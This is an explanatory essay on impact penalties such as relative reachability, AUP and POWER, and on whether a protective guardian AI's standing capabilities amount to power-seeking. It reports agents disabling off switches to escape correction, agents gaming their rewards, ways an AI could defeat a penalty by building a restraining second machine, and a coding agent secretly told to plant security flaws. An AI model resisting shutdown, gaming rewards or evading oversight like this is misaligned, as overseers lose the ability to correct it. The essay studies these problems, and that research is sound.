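# Impact penalties on power and a protective AI's need for capabilities in place

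## The impact penalty and the guardian AI

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's reward according to how much its actions change things compared with a baseline, usually what would happen if the system did nothing. Researchers proposed these penalties because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so any goal given to a machine will probably leave something out. If a penalty keeps the machine's effects small, the omissions should matter less. Some penalties count changes in the AI's own abilities, since a dangerous system would probably try to become better able to achieve its goal, whatever that goal was.

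Some people hope that a very capable AI could protect the world as a guardian AI, with the continuing job of preventing catastrophes such as attacks, engineered pandemics or dangerous AI. It would need sensors, computing power and some means of responding in place before a threat appeared, and under a penalty on ability, each of these would count as a gain in power.

### Reward, policy and the Q-value

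Most work on impact penalties uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The system, called the agent, is in some situation, called its state. It chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its charger. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

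The agent aims for the largest total reward over time, and it weighs later rewards against earlier ones by discounting them. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, a can that arrives one step late counts as 0.9 of a can, and one that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. A rate near 1 makes the agent farsighted, while a rate of 0 makes it consider only the next reward.

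The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as well as possible. Suppose that searching brings the robot two cans on average and waiting brings one, that the discount rate is 0.9, and that each search has an even chance of running a high battery low or a low battery flat. With a low battery, the Q-value of searching is then about 11.3, of waiting 12.2 and of recharging 12.4. Recharging is the best choice even though it brings in no cans on that step, because a charged robot can expect more reward from later steps. An agent that plans ahead will often do things that earn nothing now but make it more able later, and much of the argument about guardians concerns such actions.

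### Why designers want a penalty

An agent maximises the reward it is given, which may differ from the reward its designers should have written. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a video-game agent that died on purpose to avoid a level where points were harder to get.

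Mistakes like these do little harm while the agent is weak. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers what happens when a powerful agent pursues ordinary goals. It could satisfy the goal of filtering spam from one account by shutting down the whole internet, or the goal of ridding a patient of cancer cells by killing her. Designers can add clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the AI's abilities.

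Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned this worry into a theorem about fixed goals that score only outcomes. They compare two systems, neither of which knows what its designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained neural network that will probably fall over, so it is useless but harmless. The second understands the world very well and optimises an arbitrary goal, so it is likely to rearrange the world to suit that goal, with far worse results for the designer. They set a threshold between these two levels of performance and define anything below it as catastrophic. They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent falls below the threshold unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information about what he or she wants.

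Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the grid it has today. Even random actions would probably cause only hiccups, because it takes skill to write a change that the company would accept. The danger comes from competent agents. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment fully and finds the best possible policy for its goal, and the researchers have in mind settings where nearly all outcomes are close to worthless to the designer. No present system fits the first assumption, and how well the second describes the real world is debatable. Still, they advise constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount, which in their model both averts catastrophe and yields valuable results. That advice is hard to reconcile with any plan for a very capable protector.

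### The form of the penalty

An impact penalty is one way to apply such a constraint. Armstrong and Levinstein give the general form, which with the now usual letter λ (they write μ) reads:

U = u − λR

Here u is the score for the task, R is a measure of the AI's impact, and the penalty strength λ sets how heavily impact counts against success. u has an upper limit and R has none, so that the AI cannot make up for a huge impact with a huge success.

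Suppose the office robot can reach a can by a short route, on which it will knock over a vase, or by a longer one. The short route is worth 1 and has an impact of 1. The long route is worth 0.9, because it takes more time, and has an impact of 0.2. When λ is zero, the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. When λ is above 0.125, the long route scores higher. When λ is above 4.5, both routes score less than zero, and the robot stays where it is.

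A designer who knew these numbers could pick a λ in the useful range, but a real designer knows neither the numbers nor whether such a range exists. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They do not think this is especially safe, because a designer might lower λ a million times with the AI still doing nothing, and the next step might skip the safe, useful settings and reach a dangerous one. There may also be no setting at which the AI is both safe and useful. News that a powerful AI had acted could by itself affect economic policy or the development of AI, in which case the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

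Experiments with current systems show milder versions of the same trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours that served as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters could name the harm they were penalising, which is easier than limiting impact in general. In the training experiments of *RLVP* (2026), an agent that received only penalties and no task reward ended every run with zero success.

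The hard part is defining R, because every action changes the world in countless small ways and R has to measure only the changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, on the theory that an AI could not take over much of the world without disturbing many of them. They also suggest checking whether the AI's presence makes much difference to any of a large collection of different goals. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is closer to the second idea, but it measures changes in the AI's own ability to achieve other goals.

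### What counts as doing nothing

An impact penalty needs a baseline against which to measure change. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Later researchers have usually used the case in which the agent takes no action, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in its review of the field.

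Turner distinguishes three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish is penalized for as long as the vase survives, because without the robot the vase would be gone. The robot does best to collect the reward and then throw the vase away. A protector under the same baseline would have a reason to undo its own rescues. Turner therefore prefers a stepwise baseline, under which the agent makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step and is penalized for a rescue only once.

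The stepwise version has its own flaw, which Turner discussed with Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, but had no clean remedy for. For example, an agent opens a door on its way out, and wind will blow in and wreck the room unless the agent closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a wrecked room, so closing the door counts as a change and incurs a penalty.

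In the same interview he explained that inaction is a sensible point of comparison because an agent that does nothing can normally still do the right thing later, once people have corrected its goal. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble where an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people really want. A guardian AI would often face such choices.

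### Guardians and standing capability

Proposals for guardian AIs vary in how much they require of the AI. The "AI Nanny" in Ben Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* would have mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. The artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the more recent *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would prevent countries from invading one another and stop large-scale bioterror. It would also keep improving itself and prevent anything that would take away its ability to protect the world, including the construction of comparably powerful AIs that are not aligned to it.

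All such designs rely on standing capability, meaning a way to detect or act that exists before any particular threat does. A town, for example, builds a fire station, buys engines, trains a crew and lays water mains, perhaps years before the fire that justifies the expense. If it waited until a fire started, the fire brigade would not be ready in time.

Suppose an AI runs the town and is subject to an impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline. Building the station changes a lot and incurs a penalty today. Leaving the plot empty matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty, even if the town burns down ten years later. *RLVP* includes the design rule that a penalty should fall on what an agent does and never on what it fails to do. The rule suits an agent with a task to finish, because the task reward gives it a reason to act. Most of a guardian's possible failures are failures to act, so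 its task reward would have to provide all of its incentive to prepare.

Armstrong and Levinstein described a version of this problem in which a single low-impact AI would refuse to help aim a laser that could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Their solution uses two AIs. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate, and each considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give its correct answer and still count as having a low impact. The scheme fails if the AIs can detect each other. It also needs people who already know about the asteroid and can divide the job into two numbers, whereas a guardian's job includes finding threats that nobody has yet described.

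### Three senses of power

Whether a guardian's preparations amount to a grab for power depends on what "power" means, and the everyday word covers at least three things.

One sense of power is the ability to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) includes Thomas Hobbes's definition of power as a person's "present means" to obtain "some future apparent Good". Hanna Pitkin supports this sense by pointing to the French *pouvoir*, "to be able". Turner also cited *pouvoir* on AXRP to support defining an AI's power as its ability to do many different things.

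Another sense of power is control over other people. Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl defined it as getting others to do what they would not otherwise do. Some philosophers treat control over others as one kind of ability, while others think the two concepts differ fundamentally. If the first view is right, a measure of an AI's general ability will include its control over people, mixed in with everything else it can do, but if the second is right, the measure may miss that control.

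The last sense is authority, a right to direct others that comes from something beyond strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates authority in fact, which people generally obey, from normative authority, whose directives give them a duty to obey. Authority can be narrow, as when a manager may set an employee's tasks at work and nothing more. Philosophers dispute its source. Consent theorists hold that only the agreement of the governed can create it, and John Locke added that no consent could entitle a ruler to destroy or enslave them. Hobbes and David Hume thought it generally enough that the state secures peace and public benefit. An AI that kept the peace without asking anyone would do well by Hobbes and Hume's standard but badly by the consent theorists'.

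The fire brigade has all three kinds of power. Its engines and ladders give it ability, it controls people when it clears a building or closes a street, and the law gives it the authority to do so. An agent can also have one kind without another, as when a newly appointed fire chief has full authority but no engines yet. The night-watchman proposal involves all three. Self-improvement would add to the AI's ability, and stopping others from building rival systems would be control over people. The author hopes for broad support from key actors, including the United States and China, and that support might give the AI some authority.

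An AI that builds standing capabilities can do more immediately, but it may not be clear until much later whether it has also gained control over people, or whether anyone has given it the right to that control. If it builds them before any threat exists, can a rule or an observer tell preparation from a bid for power?

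## How a power-based penalty is calculated and what tests of it showed

Researchers have tried two main ways of measuring an agent's abilities for a penalty. Relative reachability counts only the options that an action closes off. Turner's method, AUP, counts gains in ability as well as losses. A guardian AI building up its defences would therefore get a small penalty under relative reachability and a large one under AUP. The main argument for penalizing it anyway is that an agent might act to stop people from switching it off.

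### Charging for lost options

A simple rule penalises an agent when it can no longer return to a reference state, such as the one it started in. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that under this rule an agent receives the maximum penalty after its first irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one.

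Relative reachability looks at every state of the world (the vase on the table and the robot by the door, say). A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already in it, falls with each step the agent would need to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R_baseline(x) − R_now(x), 0)

N is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. R_baseline(x) is the reachability of x from the baseline state, and R_now(x) is its reachability from the agent's current state. The "max" turns any negative number into zero, so a gain in reachability for one state never offsets a loss for another.

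Suppose a world has 12 states, ten of which a robot could still reach if it did nothing, and the penalty ignores how many steps each one takes. An action that permanently puts three of the ten out of reach has a penalty of 3/12, or 0.25. An action that makes the other two reachable and closes off none has no penalty. If the penalty counted changes in both directions, the second action would have a penalty of 2/12, or about 0.17.

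Krakovna and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid where a box stood between the agent and its goal. If the agent took the shortest route, it pushed the box into a corner and could never retrieve it. If it took a slightly longer route, it pushed the box to the side. The agent took the short route under the all-or-nothing rule, whichever baseline the researchers used, and the longer one under relative reachability. The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, so it is feasible only in very small worlds.

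This measure would penalize an AI that built a town's fire station for ruling out other uses of the plot, but not for the new engines and crew.

### The AUP formula

AUP measures how well the agent could do at a set of goals, instead of which states it could reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it in three lines:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,do nothing)|

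SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s,do nothing)

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

R(s,a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. The sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent has not been asked to pursue. Q_i(s,a) is the Q-value the action would have if auxiliary goal i were the agent's task. Subtracting the Q-value of doing nothing gives the change in the agent's ability to achieve that goal. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 each add 2 to the sum.

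SCALE is the agent's total ability across the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing the penalty by SCALE turns it into a proportion, so its size doesn't depend on whether the auxiliary goals are scored out of 1 or out of 100. The formula then multiplies that proportion by the penalty strength λ.

Suppose the office robot can pick up a master key on its way to a soda can, and that it has three auxiliary goals: collecting staplers, keeping its battery full and staying near the window. If it does nothing, its Q-values for these goals are 10, 6 and 4, a total of 20. The key would let it reach more staplers, but fetching the key takes it away from the window, so the Q-values become 12, 6 and 3. The absolute changes are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to a penalty of 3. Dividing by 20 gives a scaled penalty of 0.15. With a λ of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.10 of reward. If only decreases in Q-values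 counted, it would lose about 0.03.

Designers can use this formula without knowing the right goal. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and broken equipment interferes with every product it could have made. Turner and colleagues reasoned that an agent that preserved its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals would probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. They therefore drew the auxiliary goals at random.

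### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in power as well as losses to discourage an AI from avoiding shutdown. They admit that penalising gains looks odd, because nobody minds a robot becoming better at the job people want done. But suppose a factory robot paints vases the wrong colour and its designers are about to switch it off and correct its goal. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so its Q-values fall to zero for every auxiliary goal. If it hides, they stay high. Since doing nothing leads to shutdown, hiding counts as a gain in ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

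Krakovna and colleagues saw this happen in a small world with an off switch. With a baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch to finish their task, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone. The researchers noted that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes that people want. A fire station, for example, raises the same Q-values as a disabled off switch.

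Even with gains included, a comparison over a single step can miss most of an action's effect. Suppose the designers will switch the robot off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. At a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch at once and running forever is worth 250. A robot that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although running forever is worth about 250 more than shutting down.

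The remedy is to look further ahead. The agent compares what it could achieve if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps with what it could achieve if it did nothing throughout. This requires a model that predicts how the world will change.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small grids where the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each run lasted at most 20 steps. In Options, the agent could push a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. In Damage, it could bump into a person, and in Correction, it could disable its off switch. Offset repeated the case of the robot that rescues a vase and then throws it away. In Interference, the agent could stop a pallet from reaching a person.

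An agent scored +1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect, but it never saw the −2. Doing both therefore scored −1, worse than the 0 for doing nothing. In Correction, the agent could not reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score was 0.

By default, the agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The plain version of AUP learned by trial and error over 6,000 rounds and compared acting with doing nothing over one step. Its results are averages over 50 trials. The full version had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

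| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Plain AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Full AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

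The plain version failed Correction because of the one-step comparison. That version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and an AUP agent then never finishes a task. Reaching the goal ends the round, which reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and the net reward is 1 − λ.

Relative reachability did worse than AUP here, but the gap had more to do with baselines and the treatment of gains than with auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

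They also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five random ones were enough for the penalty to work. If an agent's abilities at different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects", so the result suggests that abilities tend to rise and fall together. If they do, a guardian could hardly build a useful capability without raising the penalty, whichever goals its designers had drawn.

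### A larger test

A gridworld of this kind has a few dozen states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved the tests to SafeLife, a suite with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near. It earned reward for tasks such as growing grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells did not affect its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

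Learning many random goals would have taken far too long in a world this size, so the agent had only one. It first moved at random and collected 100,000 views of the grid, and a neural network learned to compress each view into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, whatever it represented. The researchers left out the scaling and raised λ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could learn its job before the penalty became large. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

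| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells, easy grids | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Grow grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Grow grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The higher rewards were surprising, since a penalty normally lowers reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty had helped the agent learn. An agent already performing as well as possible would gain nothing from it.

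With a cruder penalty, based on how many cells differed from their starting values, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and third tasks. But it earned less reward in all four tasks, and usually none in the last. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife the agent did poorly with more than two, and the researchers could not explain why.

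These results are good evidence that AUP can make an agent avoid disrupting its surroundings, but much weaker evidence about power, because none of the four tasks had an off switch or let the agent build up resources in ways that left others worse off. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary Q-values fail to reflect, which would matter a good deal for an AI acting worldwide.

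### POWER

AUP tracks an agent's ability to achieve a handful of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the same idea into a measure of power itself, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the agent's attainable utility in state s, the highest total discounted reward it could expect for a given goal. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it already is. The discount rate is γ, and the fraction in front converts a total over the whole future into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

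Suppose a goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent is one step away from k outcomes, any of which it can enter but never leave. For any goal, it does best to enter the outcome with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average value of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). This is because k points dropped at random on a line of length 1 cut it into k + 1 pieces with the same average length, and k of those pieces lie below the highest point.

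POWER is therefore 1/2 with one outcome and 2/3 with two. With ten outcomes it is 0.91, and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. The first few options add the most, so if an AI started with very little, its POWER would rise sharply when it acquired its first real choices.

AUP can heavily penalize an action that barely changes POWER. In the master key example, one ability rose by 2 and another fell by 1, so the average over the three goals rose by only a third, while the penalty was 3, the sum of the sizes of both changes. POWER also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal rewarded being off, the off state would have the highest POWER.

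Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. They prove that in many environments most goals favour such actions. Their measure covers ability, the first of the everyday senses of power. It leaves out authority, and it counts control over other people only as far as that control helps the agent achieve its goals.

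### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

A penalty on power will prevent catastrophes only if catastrophes come from gaining power. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, from 2020, is that when an AI's goal does not match what people want, the best way of achieving that goal will tend to be catastrophic because the AI has an incentive to gain power. He defines a catastrophe as something that destroys people's ability to get what they want.

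The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people can still make the future go reasonably well as long as they keep control of it, because with resources, time and competence they can recover from most setbacks. The second is that an AI would realistically take that control away only to serve its own goal better. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to harm people, or one that mismanages an electricity grid and sets off a nuclear war. He gave the conjecture a 70% probability of being true.

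Critics thought the exceptions might be common. For example, if an AI's job were to design new viruses in a laboratory, an escaped virus could kill most of humanity without making the AI any better at designing viruses. A penalty on the AI's power would apply to reading biology textbooks, which improves its skills, but not to the pandemic.

### Charging only for gains in the AI's own goal

If the conjecture is right, designers can give up trying to measure impact in general and penalise gains in power alone. Turner proposed a formula for this in 2020. The idea is that the AI should pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it:

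R_own(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × max(F(a) − F(do nothing), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s,do nothing))

All of these terms measure utility for the AI's own goal. F(a) is the attainable utility the AI can expect after taking action a, and F(do nothing) is the same after a step of inaction. V(s) is the most utility it can expect from its present state. Q(s,do nothing) is the utility it can expect if it does nothing for one step and then acts as well as possible, so the denominator is the utility it loses by wasting a step.

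The auxiliary goals were dropped because a clever agent could get around them. It might build a machine that watched it and held it back whenever it began to pursue an auxiliary goal. Its measured abilities would then stay the same, however much power it gained for its own purposes. It cannot do this with its own goal without giving up what it wants.

Turner also removed the immediate reward from the comparison. A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so because the formula used the AI's own goal, the AI would otherwise have been penalized each time it succeeded.

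The old scaling had the opposite fault, because it made the penalty lighter as the agent grew more able. With the new scaling, an agent that follows its best plan receives a substantial penalty even when its ability changes only slightly. If doing nothing is already the best plan, the denominator is zero, and under Turner's rule the AI does nothing.

Finally, he stopped penalizing losses of power. An agent that wants to achieve its goal has no reason to give up power needlessly, and many cautious plans involve giving some up.

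When an AI's goal is protection, the formula applies the full penalty to becoming better at protecting. For example, suppose an AI protects a town, with a discount rate close enough to 1 to ignore. If it does nothing on this step, its future is worth 10. It could instead perform a rescue, which earns 1 now and leaves its future worth 10, or build a fire station, which earns nothing now and raises its future to 12. Building is the better plan, so V(s) is 12, and doing nothing for a step loses 2. The rescue incurs no penalty because it leaves the AI's future unchanged. The station raises the future's value by 2, so its penalty is λ × 2/2, or λ.

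### Objections to the own-goal version

Turner tested this formula only on Correction, the gridworld with the off switch. The agent left the switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125, whereas plain AUP had needed a λ above 1. That is an improvement, but a test in one tiny world shows little about how the formula would behave elsewhere. Critics asked for a test in which the agent could do a modest job without taking over the world, do the job and take over as well, or do nothing. They suspected that the agent would switch between takeover and idleness as λ changed and never settle on the modest job, because the task reward and the penalty now directly oppose each other.

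They also doubted that the formula measures power. People care about their own ability to get what they want, but the formula limits the AI's ability to get what the AI wants. Limiting the AI's ability protects people's ability only if both depend on some general power, which random auxiliary goals at least sampled. Under the own-goal version, an agent could also smash things freely as long as this did not help it later.

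The principle is hard to define precisely. Turner compared the AI to a factory manager who must make plenty of paperclips but will be fired for increasing production capacity. One critic asked whether such a manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or find a better source of steel to reduce defects. It would be similarly unclear whether a protective AI could replace a worn-out sensor or retrain a response crew.

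The AI could also avoid the penalty by building a second machine that pursued the same goal at full strength and restrained the original AI, so that nothing the original did made any difference. Acting would then have the same effect as doing nothing, and the penalty would be zero from then on. The AI could even program the machine so that finishing it a step late did no harm. Pausing would then be as good as building, so the penalty would stay near zero during construction too.

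Turner accepted that critics had good arguments against his equations, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea. He gave a 25% chance that any simple formula would solve the problem of avoiding catastrophe.

He has since gone further and added a warning to the start of the 2020 proposal that it treats a reward function as if it specified a goal, which he now considers a serious misconception. He sees reward as a signal that shapes a system during training, more like a setting for how much the system should learn from each example. The own-goal formula and the definition of POWER both describe an agent that collects as much reward as it can. If training does not produce such agents, the formula and the definition are less useful for predicting what real systems will do.

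### Tests on language-model agents

Relative reachability dates from 2018, and the AUP experiments, the definition of POWER and the own-goal version date from 2019 to 2021. The most capable agents now run on language models, and there is no practical way to calculate their Q-values for a list of auxiliary goals.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, which were weaker language models in the experiments. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The user chooses an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and λ, which is no longer fixed, rises after each bad outcome and falls after each good one. Overman and Bayati prove that over a long run the rate will settle at or below the target, provided that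 the overseers always score other actions differently from the baseline and that the baseline itself does no harm.

In one experiment a coding agent worked on 300 real software problems, and in about half of them the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution. With no penalty, 55% of the solutions the system chose had such a flaw, and it solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, flawed solutions fell to 5.0%, and the system solved 14.3% of the problems, only slightly more than the 12% it would have solved by always choosing the minimal solution used as the baseline. Results were better in text adventure games. In one game, with a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer ethical violations and earned about as much as it did with no penalty.

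These experiments show that a penalty of this form can restrain a strong agent with the help of weaker ones, though the size of the tradeoff depends on the task. They do not test a penalty on power, because the overseers judged whether code looked suspicious or conduct looked unethical, and nobody measured what the agents became able to do. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to limiting power itself. It treats an agent's power as the set of tools available to it and, instead of applying a penalty, withholds any tool that a model predicts will lead to harm.

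Overman and Bayati say that their method suits steady rates of failure better than very rare catastrophes, which are what a guardian exists to prevent. Their assumption about the baseline would be no easier for a guardian to satisfy. In the coding experiment, the cautious choice was a smaller piece of work with no deliberate flaw. A guardian's cautious choice is to build nothing, which is harmless only until a threat arrives.

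## Which capabilities a protector needs before a threat appears

How much a guardian AI has to build in advance depends on how quickly threats develop. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a threat to irreversible harm. A guardian needs a standing capability when:

build time + use time > warning time

Use time covers the steps other than building: noticing the sign, deciding what to do and acting.

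Suppose a response force takes 30 days to build and half a day to use, and a threat gives 3 days of warning. A guardian that starts building when the warning comes will have its force ready 27 days too late. Most of the force, though perhaps not all of it, therefore has to exist beforehand. Of the 30 days, suppose training a crew takes 20, making the equipment takes 8, and moving everything into position takes 2. With a trained crew and finished equipment in a depot, the guardian needs only 2.5 days to deploy and use them, so it can leave them there until a threat appears.

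Earlier warning can replace some of this preparation. If better sensors detected the same threat 31 days ahead, the guardian could start with nothing and still finish in time.

Warning times vary, and a protector that prepared for the average would often be late. Someone has to choose the shortest warning it should be able to handle, and the shorter that warning, the more capabilities it needs in place beforehand. Someone also has to estimate the warning times, and anyone who wanted a large force for other reasons, including the AI, would have a motive to underestimate them. Even an honest estimate shows only that a capability has to exist early to work. The capability could still cost more than the damage the threat would do, or be more dangerous than the threat.

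### Warning times for missiles, intruders and pandemics

Nuclear missiles launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and those launched at sea, closer to its shores, in about half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the command of nuclear forces. In that time, radars and satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it and brief the President, and any order to retaliate has to reach the forces. Analysts cited in the 2024 version estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

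Attacks on computer networks can be faster still. Security companies have long measured "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer it compromises to another on the same network. It is a rough stand-in for irreversible harm, since an intruder that has spread is much harder to remove. CrowdStrike (2026), the company that introduced the measure, puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In its 2018 report, the average was almost two hours.

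*AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a metric because AI agents leave defenders almost no gap to measure. In one campaign against healthcare organisations in Argentina, defences blocked an agent's first attempt and it switched tactics 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. Amazon recorded an agent completing a whole attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike used to tell defenders to detect an intruder in one minute, investigate in ten and fix the problem in sixty. A sixty-minute repair fails the warning-time test when the average breakout time is 29 minutes.

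These companies sell protection against such attacks and see only some of them. Rapid7, a competitor, found that people still run most of the attacks it tracks. But it also found that attackers exploit serious flaws in three days on average, which leaves defenders little time. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration.

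Pandemics develop more slowly, but defences against them also take longer. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time for a new virus to 100 days. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. A pandemic has no single moment of irreversible harm, so every day saved helps. The 100-day target depends on things that must already exist, such as prototype vaccines for related viruses, networks of clinics ready to run trials, and factories.

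### Detection

A protector must build its sensors before it has any warning of a threat, because the sensors provide the warning. Without them, it effectively has no warning time, however slowly the threat develops.

A protector can still add some sensors after a threat appears. In a town, the smoke alarms have to be in place before the fire, but the fire brigade can bring its own thermal cameras. Doctors who notice an unusual cluster of pneumonia can send samples to a laboratory, which identifies the virus and designs a test for it. Only the broad layer of detection, which picks up the first sign of trouble, has to be in place beforehand. Unfortunately, this layer also collects the most information about people who have nothing to do with any threat.

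How broad monitoring has to be depends on what the protector is looking for. Nuclear weapons programmes are large enough for satellites to see, but a few people in a small laboratory might make a biological weapon. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann estimate that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. Even that might fail. They point out that the illegal drug trade secretly moves huge sums of money despite decades of effort to stop it, and that an unauthorised weapons laboratory could use the same channels.

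### Analysis and computing

Someone or something has to work out which signals matter, and the guardian need not own all the computers used for this. Data centres take a long time to build, but existing ones can switch to a new job quickly, so a guardian could have the right to take over computers that normally do other work. The models and a record of normal activity, however, have to exist before a threat appears.

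Human judgement is harder to expand at short notice, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what happens when detection outruns it. The company launched the project in April 2026 to let selected organisations use a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

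| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
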